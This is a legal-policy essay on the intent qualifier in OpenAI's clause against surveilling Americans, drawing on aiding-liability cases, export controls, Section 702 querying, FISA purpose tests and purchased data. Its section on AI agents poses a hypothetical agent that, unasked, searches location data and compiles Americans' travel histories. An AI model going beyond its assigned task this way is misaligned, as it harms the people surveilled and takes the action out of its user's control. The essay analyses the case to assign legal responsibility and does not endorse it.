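A provider might also prefer not to know what a customer does with its system, because someone could accuse it of helping if it learned that the customer was tracking Americans and kept supplying the system anyway. Three recent Supreme Court decisions make that accusation hard to sustain.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that social media companies had aided ISIS by hosting and recommending its content and doing too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously required "conscious and culpable participation" and found that the allegations did not show it, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. General knowledge that terrorists may be using a service open to everyone was not enough, according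 to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*. In a concurrence reprinted by LexBlog, Justice Jackson wrote that she joined on the understanding that the ruling was narrow and rested on the particular allegations.

Two years later the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided the illegal sales that arm its drug cartels. A merchant is not liable for every crime committed with its goods, even if it knows that "in some fraction of cases misuse will occur" (quoted in Weil, *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable*, 2025).

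The decision most relevant to a provider is *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, issued on 25 March 2026. Cox supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

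All nine justices thought Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. He wrote that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the service to be used for infringement. To show that intent, a copyright owner must show either that the provider induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its product as a tool for piracy, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

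By analogy, a provider such as OpenAI would be safe from liability in most circumstances. Even a general-purpose AI system that seldom refuses a request has many lawful uses, and a contract that forbids surveillance is poor evidence that the provider encouraged it. The Court counted Cox's warnings and terminations in Cox's favor, though the terminations were few, and mentioned that Cox's terms prohibited infringement. A usage restriction may therefore help protect the company that wrote it even if the company enforces it weakly.

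The analogy is limited because Cox sold a standard service to the public, whereas a provider that adapts a model for one military customer, and has cleared staff working alongside that customer, is more closely involved. The ruling also concerns copyright, although the law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, sees potential implications for generative AI services.

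Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not the rule. She wrote that an internet company could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy. Congress had given internet companies a defense if they adopted a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and she thought the ruling left them no reason to adopt one. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its users' infringement.

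She relied for that purpose on the tort definition of intent, which knowledge can satisfy. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox lacked such knowledge because each notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

The two opinions would give a provider different incentives to monitor how its AI is used. If liability depends on specific knowledge, as Sotomayor proposed, a provider that reads the Pentagon's queries and learns which analyst is tracking Americans increases its risk of liability. A provider that never reads them faces less risk, unless a court finds that it was willfully blind. Under Thomas's rule, reading the queries adds no liability on its own, so a provider gains nothing by staying ignorant. This may make monitoring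 slightly safer for a company that wants to do it, but the rule also removes the penalty for learning of a breach and doing nothing about it.

The meaning of "intent" also remains unsettled after the decision. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", although they caution critics not to miss the bigger picture. A Pentagon lawyer could cite *Cox* to argue that knowing about a result is different from intending it, while OpenAI's lawyers could cite Sotomayor's concurrence for the opposite view, though only two justices signed it.

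### Export controls: a duty not to look away

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export rules, defines "knowledge" to include "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. It infers that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". Under this definition, deliberate avoidance, the second step of *Global-Tech*, is one way of proving the first step rather than a separate requirement.

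The Bureau tells exporters, "Do not self-blind". A company gains no protection by instructing its sales staff not to ask what a customer wants a product for, and the Bureau would usually treat the instruction as making a violation worse. Its guidance also lists red flags, signs that a buyer may be hiding the real use or destination, such as a customer who won't discuss the end use, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, or a freight company named as the final destination. An exporter that notices a red flag must inquire before shipping.

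In May 2025 the Bureau applied this approach to AI chips. Its new red flags included a data center that could not show it had the power and cooling to run the chips it was ordering. In a separate policy statement on computing services, the Bureau warned that a company may need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center will use them to train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The broad definition of knowledge applies here too, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask whom the data center works for.

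The Bureau went further in January 2026, when it began to consider some chip sales to China case by case. Its conditions included procedures for screening customers and preventing unauthorized remote use of the chips. An applicant that cannot describe such procedures fails the condition, regardless of what it knows or suspects.

A contract could borrow the export definition by stating that "intentionally" includes awareness of a high probability that the data covers Americans. That would apply to the agency that has the registration column deleted, and would avoid the argument over how much active effort willful blindness requires. It would not settle what the agency must know about individual phones. It would also not help if the parties insisted that "intentionally" requires purpose, because the export definition only broadens what counts as knowledge. Red flags work in export control partly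 because a seller sees the order, the address and the payment, but a provider whose system runs on a classified network may see much less.

### Knowledge split across an agency

OpenAI's clause that its system "shall not be intentionally used" doesn't specify whose intention matters. In the phone-data case, one analyst did everything, but a large agency might divide the work among three people. A procurement officer knows that the file includes 10,000 American phones. An analyst, who believes that all the phones are foreign, asks the system to find suspicious travel. A colleague then reviews the 2,000 travel histories, which don't include names or nationalities, and passes the most interesting to another office. Together they know enough to conclude that the agency is analyzing Americans' movements, but none of them knows enough individually.

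The best-known case on combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but it reported none of these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved this instruction. It reasoned that companies divide work, and therefore knowledge, among their employees, and that this should not let them escape liability.

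By this reasoning, the agency in the example knows that it is analyzing Americans' movements. But Hagemann and Grinstein, in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), argue that people have read too much into the case. The bank's staff had good reason to suspect that the withdrawals were reportable and did not look into it, so the result can be explained by willful blindness, without combining what innocent people knew.

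The federal appeals court in Washington was similarly sceptical in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), in which a government contractor was accused of hiding conflicts of interest. The trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew. The appeals court set the verdict aside because this allowed jurors to assemble a guilty state of mind from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", even if the employees had never been in contact. The Pentagon could fairly cite that decision against OpenAI. It seems odd to say that the agency surveilled Americans intentionally if nobody there could have put the facts together, although this argument is weaker if the agency arranged the work to prevent anyone from doing so.

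Purpose is harder to combine than knowledge, because three people with harmless aims do not together have a harmful one, even if their partial information is complete when combined. A federal trial court wrote in *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990) that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees, but that their specific intent cannot be aggregated in the same way.

An agency may still violate the clause if a supervisor wants to know which Americans have visited a certain country and divides the task so that her staff do not realize what she is after. She has the forbidden purpose, and the clause does not require the person who types the request to share it. Dividing the work makes her purpose harder to prove, because the provider can see only the query the innocent analyst wrote. Memos and meetings inside the agency would be better evidence.

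### An AI agent that nobody told to search

AI agents, which plan and take their own steps to complete a task, make the question even harder. Suppose the analyst asks an agent to identify a foreign group's couriers and gives it access to several databases. The agent finds that three couriers stayed at addresses in Chicago. It then searches the location data for Americans who visited those addresses and compiles a history of each person's travel. The analyst didn't ask for this or expect it. If only human intentions count, nobody intended this detailed surveillance of Americans.

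In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI systems lack intentions in the sense the law normally requires, so rules that depend on intention could leave no one responsible for harmful conduct. They propose objective standards instead. The law could hold the people and companies behind an AI system to a duty of reasonable care, or treat the system as if it had intended the ordinary consequences of its actions. They also argue that someone who hands a task to an AI system should owe at least as much care as someone who gives it to a human employee.

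In the example, this would mean asking how a court would judge a human assistant who had made the same search. An assistant who looked up Americans at three addresses and compiled their travel histories would plainly have acted deliberately, even if she did it to help find couriers. If the Pentagon is responsible for its assistants' work, it should be responsible for the agent's. The proposal is attractive as a rule for legislators to adopt, but OpenAI's published text does not say that an AI system's choices count as its user's intentions, and a court might be unwilling to add that rule.

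Ayres and Balkin may also give up on AI intentions too soon. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that researchers can test and that does not depend on consciousness. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome by other means would remove its reason to act as it does. An investigator could rerun the courier search and supply the Chicago visitors' travel histories at the start. If the agent no longer searched for them, getting those histories was one of its aims. If it ran the same broad search and the Americans' histories turned up along with everyone else's, they were a by-product.

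This resembles the test that separates the two bomber pilots, and it has an advantage over testing a human analyst, whose work can't be rerun with one fact changed. It would still leave a gap between the agent's intention and the Pentagon's, which narrows once the analyst reads the result. If she sees that the agent compiles Americans' travel histories and gives it the same task the next day, she knows it will probably compile them again. If she finds the histories useful, she may well want it to.

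## Incidental collection under Section 702

A Pentagon lawyer could support a narrow reading of OpenAI's clause by citing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government collect foreigners' emails, calls and messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each foreigner. The government also collects many messages from Americans this way, though it may not "intentionally" target them.

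OpenAI's clause would rarely apply directly to this program. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI do the collecting. The Pentagon has said that the NSA will not use OpenAI's service without a new agreement, and the FBI is part of the Justice Department, not the Pentagon. But Section 702 is a precedent for the clause's wording, and its history shows what happens when auditors try to enforce rules about purpose. Section 702 does not cover purchased data or collection under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that authorizes much American spying abroad.

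### What agencies may not do intentionally

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) quotes the main statutory bans. The Board is a federal watchdog, though its staff wrote this report and no quorum of members voted on it. Under the statute, the government may not intentionally:

- target anyone it knows to be in the United States
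- target someone abroad as a way of getting at "a particular, known person" who it has reason to think is inside the country
- target a U.S. person abroad
- acquire a message if it knows that the sender and all the intended recipients are in the United States

Suppose the NSA wants to read the emails of Anna, an American in Ohio. It cannot target her under Section 702, so it targets Viktor, an arms broker in Belgrade who writes to her. This is reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner abroad to obtain the communications of a particular person in the United States.

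Reverse targeting is hard to prove if Viktor is also worth watching. The NSA could say that it wanted Viktor's messages and collected Anna's incidentally, and its request to collect his email would look the same either way. The words "particular, known person" also narrow the ban. An analyst who targets Viktor to find out which Americans write to him has no particular American in mind, so she does not appear to violate it. OpenAI's clause is broader in this respect, because it covers deliberate tracking of Americans whether or not the user already knows who they are.

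### One email from collection to search

Suppose instead that the NSA really is interested in Viktor. Before collecting his email, an analyst must reasonably conclude that he and everyone else known to use the address are foreigners abroad. She must also expect him to have information about foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation or international drug trafficking. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, reviews the permitted categories and the agencies' procedures once a year, but no judge approves the choice of Viktor. The bans on intentional targeting apply when the analyst chooses a target.

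Anna then emails Viktor about a shipment of machine parts. His email is under surveillance, so the government gets her message. The NSA did not target Anna, so her message is incidental collection, even though the agency could foresee that an arms broker would hear from some Americans. The government gets her correspondence with Viktor but not the rest of her mailbox.

The message goes into a database of "unminimized" information, which analysts have not yet turned into finished intelligence reports. With narrow exceptions, the FBI can search it only if Viktor is relevant to one of the FBI's full national security investigations. In 2025 the FBI had access to information from about 3% of Section 702 targets.

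Months later, an FBI agent types Anna's email address into the database and reads her message. He plainly meant to find it. But he has not violated the ban on intentionally targeting her, because the ban covers collection and the government already had the message. His search is a U.S.-person query, a search of data already collected that uses a term identifying a U.S. person. It must meet a different set of conditions:

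- He must have the purpose of retrieving foreign intelligence.
- He must have a specific factual basis for thinking that the search will probably retrieve some.
- He must design the search so that it does not unnecessarily bring up other information.

These conditions restrict why he may search for Anna's messages, but they do not stop him from searching for them deliberately. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants agents to obtain a warrant for such searches, calls them "backdoor searches" in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026).

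### How far the precedent helps the sceptic

The collection of Anna's email fits the sceptic's first premise, because the NSA could foresee such messages but was not seeking them. All three federal appeals courts that have considered incidental collection under Section 702 held that it needs no warrant.

The FBI agent's search goes beyond the premise because he wanted Anna's messages. The government satisfied the intent rule when it collected them, and it could then deliberately search for her. A drafter who applies an intent qualifier only to collection therefore fails to cover deliberate surveillance as well as by-products.

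Differences in wording weaken Section 702 as evidence about OpenAI's clause. "Targeting" someone already means aiming at her, so the statute's prohibition would probably not cover incidental collection even without the word "intentionally". "Surveillance" can include people it isn't aimed at, since a camera pointed at a bank also records people walking past. OpenAI's second sentence also covers the "use" of commercial data, not just its purchase, so it would appear to prohibit an analyst from searching purchased records for Anna by name.

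### Mistakes about who the target is

Inadvertent collection means gathering data by mistake. If Viktor turned out to be an American citizen, the NSA would have collected his messages inadvertently. The same applies if he flew to Chicago and the agency kept collecting because it had not noticed. The word "intentionally" may keep such mistakes from violating the statutory ban, but the government still records them as failures to follow its targeting procedures. Agency rules also generally require it to destroy what it collected.

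These failures are rare by the government's measure. From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA's targeting compliance rate was at least 99.82% and the FBI's at least 99.96%, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The rate compares incidents over six months with the average number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers under collection. The government had about 291,824 targets in 2024. If each had used only one identifier, a rate of 99.82% would mean about 525 incidents in six months, some of them paperwork errors or late notices.

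The rate does not measure how many Americans are in Anna's position, because collecting her email was lawful and does not count as an incident. It is also weak evidence about reverse targeting. An analyst who secretly wanted Anna's emails but had good evidence that Viktor was a foreign arms broker could file the same paperwork as an honest colleague, and her request would probably count as compliant.

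### Whether searches need a warrant

The leading case on searches like the one for Anna is *United States v. Hasbajrami*. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident living in Brooklyn, at a New York airport in 2011 as he was about to fly to Turkey. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorism. The government had used Section 702 to collect emails between him and foreigners.

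In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the incidental collection of a defendant's emails. It reasoned that terrorists' messages to people inside the United States are at least as important to monitor as their messages to each other. But it treated searching the stored messages as "a separate Fourth Amendment event", which itself had to be reasonable, and sent the case back because it did not know enough about the searches.

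The trial judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, ruled in December 2024 that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching for the defendant's messages. She thought it would be paradoxical to let agents search without a warrant for communications that the program is designed to avoid collecting. She still allowed the government to use the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules at the time.

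The trial judge's reasoning supports the distinction between a by-product and a deliberate search, since she found that the government's innocent purpose in targeting a foreigner did not excuse its later search for an American's communications. But her ruling does not bind other courts, and in March and April 2025 the surveillance court approved new query procedures that still let agents search for foreign intelligence without a warrant.

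### Enforcing a rule about purpose

The rule that agents must have a proper purpose for their searches did not prevent widespread misuse. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. From 2019 to 2021, the Justice Department identified tens of thousands of improper FBI queries from "batch jobs", in which an agent runs many search terms at once under a single justification.

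Some improper searches were unintentional. FBI agents could search several databases at once, and until 2021 the software included Section 702 data unless they opted out, so many searched it without meaning to. The FBI then changed the default so that agents had to opt in. Its U.S.-person queries fell 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first six months of 2021 to 223,041 in the next six. The new default does not explain the whole fall, because one user had run almost all of the earlier queries in a few huge batches, looking for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat.

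The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act turned several of the FBI's internal reforms into law in April 2024. Before searching for Anna, an agent must now write down the facts that make him expect to find foreign intelligence and, except in an emergency, get approval from a supervisor or FBI lawyer. Searches for politicians and journalists need the approval of the FBI's deputy director. The Justice Department must audit every U.S.-person query within 180 days.

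The auditors see the search term, the written justification, the date and the agent's name. They can use these to check whether he had a factual basis for the search, but not to determine his motive. An agent who looked up his ex-wife would have to invent a connection to foreign intelligence, and an approver or auditor could ask him for evidence of it. An agent with a bad motive could still pass if he had good evidence.

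The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that 98.66% of the FBI's U.S.-person queries complied fully in the first year under the 2024 law, and that 99.3% met the main test of purpose, factual basis and design. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be engaged in "widespread noncompliant querying". Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because auditors used to review only a sample of offices. The error rate in the six months to May 2024 was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without the mistakes of one analyst who misunderstood the rules.

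### What the published numbers count

The government had about 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, up 20% from 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A target can be a person, a group or an organization, and one target may use several email addresses. The figure does not measure how many messages the government collected or how many Americans wrote them.

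The FBI's figures for U.S.-person queries count something else.

| Year | U.S.-person query terms the FBI used |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The total is the number of unique search terms, so an agent who searches Anna's email address ten times adds one, while an agent who searches her name, email address and phone number adds three. Some terms identify companies rather than people. The reporting year ends on 30 November.

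The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center reported a combined 7,724 search terms in 2025. Adding this figure to the FBI's total would be misleading because it may include terms that were approved but never used, and it excludes NSA searches that covered only metadata, such as who contacted whom.

Even the FBI's own figures are not fully comparable from year to year, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence writes that its counting method "does not change" (it sometimes revises old numbers). During 2025, the FBI began to count searches made with a filter, which it had left out of its earlier totals. This may explain part of the rise from 2024 to 2025, but the published figures do not show how much.

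### The filter that left no record

The filter had been in one of the FBI's main storage systems since 2014. After running a search, an agent could use it to list the people who had communicated with the surveillance targets in his results. The list could show how often each person appeared, and the agent could select a name to read that person's messages.

Suppose an agent searched for Viktor, a foreigner, without needing the approval required for an American. He could then select Anna from the list and read the emails she had sent Viktor. If he had typed her address into the search box in late 2024, he would have needed a written justification and approval, and the Justice Department would have audited the search. He needed no justification or approval to use the filter, and the system did not record that he had selected her.

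Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter while visiting an FBI field office in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that each use was a new query, told the surveillance court and had the FBI switch the filter off. The FBI switched it back on after changing the software to record each use and prompt users for the required information.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff and the Brennan Center agree on most of these facts but disagree about how much they matter. The Board's staff considered the privacy risks "likely to have been minimal", because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already retrieved. They added that the Justice Department thought most of the filtered searches would have met the query standard, and that its investigation had found no sign of improper ones. The Brennan Center calls the episode a systemic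 violation of the 2024 law. It argues that nobody knows the true number of queries in 2024, and that the high compliance rate means little if auditors never saw some of the searches.

The Brennan Center has the stronger argument about the statistics. The 98.66% rate covers only queries that the FBI identified, and a failure to find abuse is weak evidence when the system kept no record of use. The staff's argument about overlapping results would also apply to every U.S.-person query, since all of them retrieve messages that the government already has, and Congress still required approval for singling out an American. But the Brennan Center has not shown that agents used the filter to spy on people improperly, and an agent who had run a proper search for Viktor may often have had good reason to read Anna's replies.

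The 2024 law may also have encouraged agents to use the filter, since it added paperwork to ordinary queries while the filter still required none. The Justice Department has anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff may be reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it, which also avoids the paperwork. If so, the fall in recorded queries overstates the fall in how often agents look at Americans' messages.

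An AI system could create a similar gap. An agent might ask it to summarize everything Viktor's contacts had told him and get an account of Anna's emails without typing or selecting her name. An auditor who checked only the agent's search terms would not see that the summary covered Anna's emails.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

The filter problem continued after the FBI's repair. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the program for another year but objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Prospect (2026). The opinion is classified, but the Brennan Center, relying on the Times and The Washington Post, says that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If this is right, all three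 agencies' query figures for 2025 are incomplete.

The Board's staff published their report two weeks after the ruling, but it covers procedures that the court approved in 2025 and discusses only the FBI's older filter. Its favorable conclusions therefore do not answer the new allegations.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long sought limits on the program, described the opinion to colleagues in a classified letter. In a public letter, he wrote that it "describes serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). The Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and its senior Democrat both support the program, but they also asked the administration to publish the opinion. The administration did not publish it, and *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the legal deadline passed in September.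 On 29 October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

### The case for the program

The government's defenders can point to the same ruling as evidence that judges do more than approve whatever agencies propose. The court also intervened in February 2025, when the NSA and CIA wanted to use Section 702 against drug trafficking. Information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to protect the country, not merely related to protecting it. The court rejected the agencies' proposed procedures because they did not adequately reflect this standard. It approved revised versions in April.

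But the judges depend heavily on what the government tells them. The FBI's filter had existed for more than ten years before the Justice Department told the court that using it counted as a query.

Section 702 intelligence appears to be valuable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that in 2025 the NSA's Section 702 reporting contributed to 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary. The program also helped the government discover a planned attack on a concert in Europe, and foreign police then arrested the plotters. These examples come from the intelligence agencies, though the Board's staff also had access to classified material.

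Most of this evidence supports collecting foreigners' messages, which few of the program's critics want to stop. The harder question is whether agents should be able to search those messages for Americans without a warrant. In 2023, the FBI identified an American terrorist who had researched specific infrastructure sites. It searched for him in Section 702 data and disrupted the potential attack less than a month after first identifying him. Such searches can also help the FBI find and warn Americans whom foreign hackers have attacked. The Board's staff worry that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline now discourage agents from running useful searches.

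### The lapse in June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that it was about to expire for the first time. Collection has continued because the law allows it until the court's most recent yearly approval expires. American companies must still hand over messages, although some lawmakers feared that a company might challenge this in court (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

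The court's approval runs until 17 March 2027. As of late November, supporters were trying to renew the law before January, when a new Congress takes office with Democrats in control of both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a Republican senator's plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act quickly because he expects "a very different 702" if it waits until next year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms.

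They have long sought a warrant requirement, among other reforms. The FBI would then generally have to show a judge evidence about Anna before reading her emails. Currently, the FBI records its own reasons and the Justice Department checks them afterwards.

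## Purchased data and the test of purpose in surveillance law

OpenAI's clause mentions data the government buys, which Section 702 does not cover. Pentagon intelligence units buy this data under Executive Order 12333, and their rules distinguish between the records a unit seeks and the records that merely come with those. Two older surveillance rules made similar distinctions. One required a foreign intelligence purpose for a wiretap, and the other required business records to be relevant to an investigation before the government could demand them.

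### "The purpose" of a wiretap

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a special court approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The original text required a senior official, usually the director of the FBI, to certify that "the purpose" of the wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence. Congress wanted to stop officials from tapping a target such as an embassy when they really wanted information about an individual for unrelated reasons.

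The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did not say what should happen if officials had two purposes. A spy's phone calls may reveal a foreign government's plans and also provide the evidence to convict him. In *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung*, a 1980 case about a wiretap that predated the Act, a federal appeals court held that the government could wiretap without a warrant only while it was acting "primarily" for foreign intelligence reasons. Several other appeals courts then applied a "primary purpose" test to the Act.

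The judges in *Truong* decided when the main purpose had changed by looking at when the Justice Department's prosecutors took the lead. The department eventually responded by keeping prosecutors away from intelligence wiretaps. Its 1995 rules restricted contact between prosecutors and the FBI, creating a barrier that people called "the wall". Officials came to apply the rules so strictly that prosecutors could give no meaningful advice once anyone was considering a prosecution.

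After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government asked Congress to amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act so that gathering foreign intelligence had to be only "a purpose" of surveillance, rather than "the purpose". Congress settled on "a significant purpose" in the Patriot Act that October. The surveillance court still tried to keep much of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations, and the government brought the first appeal in the court's history.

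In *In re Sealed Case* (2002), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review sided with the government. It called the line drawn in *Truong* "inherently unstable, unrealistic, and confusing". Prosecuting a spy is one way of stopping him, so the two purposes overlap. Treating prosecutors' involvement as the sign of a bad purpose also discouraged officials from working together, and testimony to Congress had suggested that this may have led the FBI to miss chances to anticipate the September 11 attacks.

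Under the new test, the government needs some foreign intelligence purpose beyond prosecution. It meets the test if it has "a realistic option" of dealing with the agent other than by prosecution. It fails if its only aim is to punish past crimes, or if it uses the wiretap to investigate an unrelated ordinary crime. The court determines the purpose from the certifying official's statement, without asking who started the investigation, but can demand more from the official if it doubts the statement.

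Judges could not observe purpose, so they used the organization chart as a stand-in, and officials rearranged their work to suit it. If a provider enforcing OpenAI's clause treated certain words in a query as the sign of a forbidden purpose, users could similarly reword their queries.

Mixed purposes would also make the clause hard to apply. Suppose an analyst suspects that an American is helping foreign couriers and asks the AI system where he has been. Her purpose is to gather foreign intelligence, but she is also deliberately tracking a U.S. person. The clause appears to forbid this regardless of her reason for tracking him, but the Pentagon could argue that the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws" still allows lawful intelligence work.

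Congress allowed more surveillance by changing "the" to "a significant", because a wiretap needed a legitimate purpose and that purpose could now be a smaller share of the reason for it. The same change would restrict more surveillance in OpenAI's clause, which forbids a purpose and would therefore cover more if a secondary wish to watch Americans were enough. The published text doesn't specify a share, but ordinary usage favors OpenAI, since a burglar who breaks in partly for the money and partly to settle a grudge intends both.

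### When "relevant" covered nearly everyone

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order a company to hand over "any tangible things", including business records. A 1998 law had required specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 required only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

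From May 2006, the court used this wording to order phone companies to give the NSA their call records every day. The order to Verizon covered all calls with at least one end in the United States, including local ones. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. An analyst would start with a number that the agency reasonably suspected of links to terrorism, then find the phones that had been in contact with it and the contacts of those phones. Until 2014, the analyst could take a third step, to the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had contacted 100 others, with no overlap, the third step would have led from one number to about a million phones.

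The public learned of the program in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former government contractor. That March, Senator Wyden had asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." *The Intercept* compares that answer with the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause. The comparison is imperfect because the NSA had sought these records on purpose, so Clapper's answer was false even under a narrow definition of "wittingly."

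The government defended the program by arguing that all the records were relevant because it could not know in advance which ones it would need. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). The judges accepted that relevance is a generous standard. Courts had upheld very broad subpoenas, including one for two years of money order applications above $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City. But those subpoenas were limited by time or subject, and each served a defined inquiry. The government could not name the particular investigation to which everyone's call records were relevant. It was in effect treating all counterterrorism work as one enormous investigation, and the court called this reading of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted".

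The ruling rested on the statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could in effect overrule it, as Judge Sack noted in his concurrence in *ACLU v. Clapper*. Congress instead passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015. The Act kept the word "relevant" but required each request to use a "specific selection term", such as one identifying a person, an account or a device. The Second Circuit later wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance (quoted in emptywheel, *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant*, 2015). The surveillance court still let the NSA restart bulk collection for a 180-day transition, according to the ACLU, which had brought the case.

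"Relevant" describes a connection between records and an inquiry, not a state of mind, so Section 215 is weak evidence of how courts read "intentionally". It is better evidence of what can happen to a limiting word when the government interprets it in secret. The surveillance court renewed the program 41 times, and an appeals court rejected the government's reading once an opponent could argue against it. The reform also moved the test from the reason for a request to its form, so a judge can check whether an application names a particular phone without asking why the government wants the records.

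### Data the Pentagon buys

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when the government compels disclosure. They therefore buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning and that no independent court has reviewed it. A bill to prohibit many such purchases passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

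Executive Order 12333 leaves the detailed rules to each department. In August 2016, the Pentagon revised the manual for its intelligence units and changed the meaning of "collection". Under the old manual, a unit had collected information only once it officially accepted it for use, according to Techdirt's *Pentagon Issues First Update To Domestic Surveillance Guidelines In 35 Years*. A unit could therefore hold a file for some time before the limits on keeping Americans' data began to apply. Under the new manual, a unit collects information as soon as it receives it. The manual also has separate rules for Americans' data collected intentionally and data collected incidentally, according to a U.S. Pacific Command article on the change.

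The manual treats Americans' data as incidentally collected if an intelligence unit did not deliberately seek it, even if the unit expected to receive it. If a unit bought the file in the phone-data case, it would collect the records of all 10,000 American phones on the day the file arrived. That collection would be incidental as long as the unit wanted the file for the foreign phones, even if the seller's description listed the American ones.

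The new definition of collection protects Americans better than the old one because a unit can no longer postpone the rules by leaving a file unopened. But privacy advocates objected to what the manual permits. Robyn Greene of the Open Technology Institute told Defense One (2016) that the manual was "making kosher" a form of internet surveillance that allows very wide incidental collection of Americans' information, even if only for a limited time.

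Laperruque's hypothetical figure of nearly a million Americans in the Muslim prayer app's data depends on the app having 98 million users. Just Security describes the 98 million as worldwide downloads, which would make the number of users harder to estimate. It adds that US Special Operations Command, which bought that data, also bought access to data from other consumer apps with millions of users in the United States. The command could therefore expect to get a lot of Americans' data, whatever share of the prayer app's users were American.

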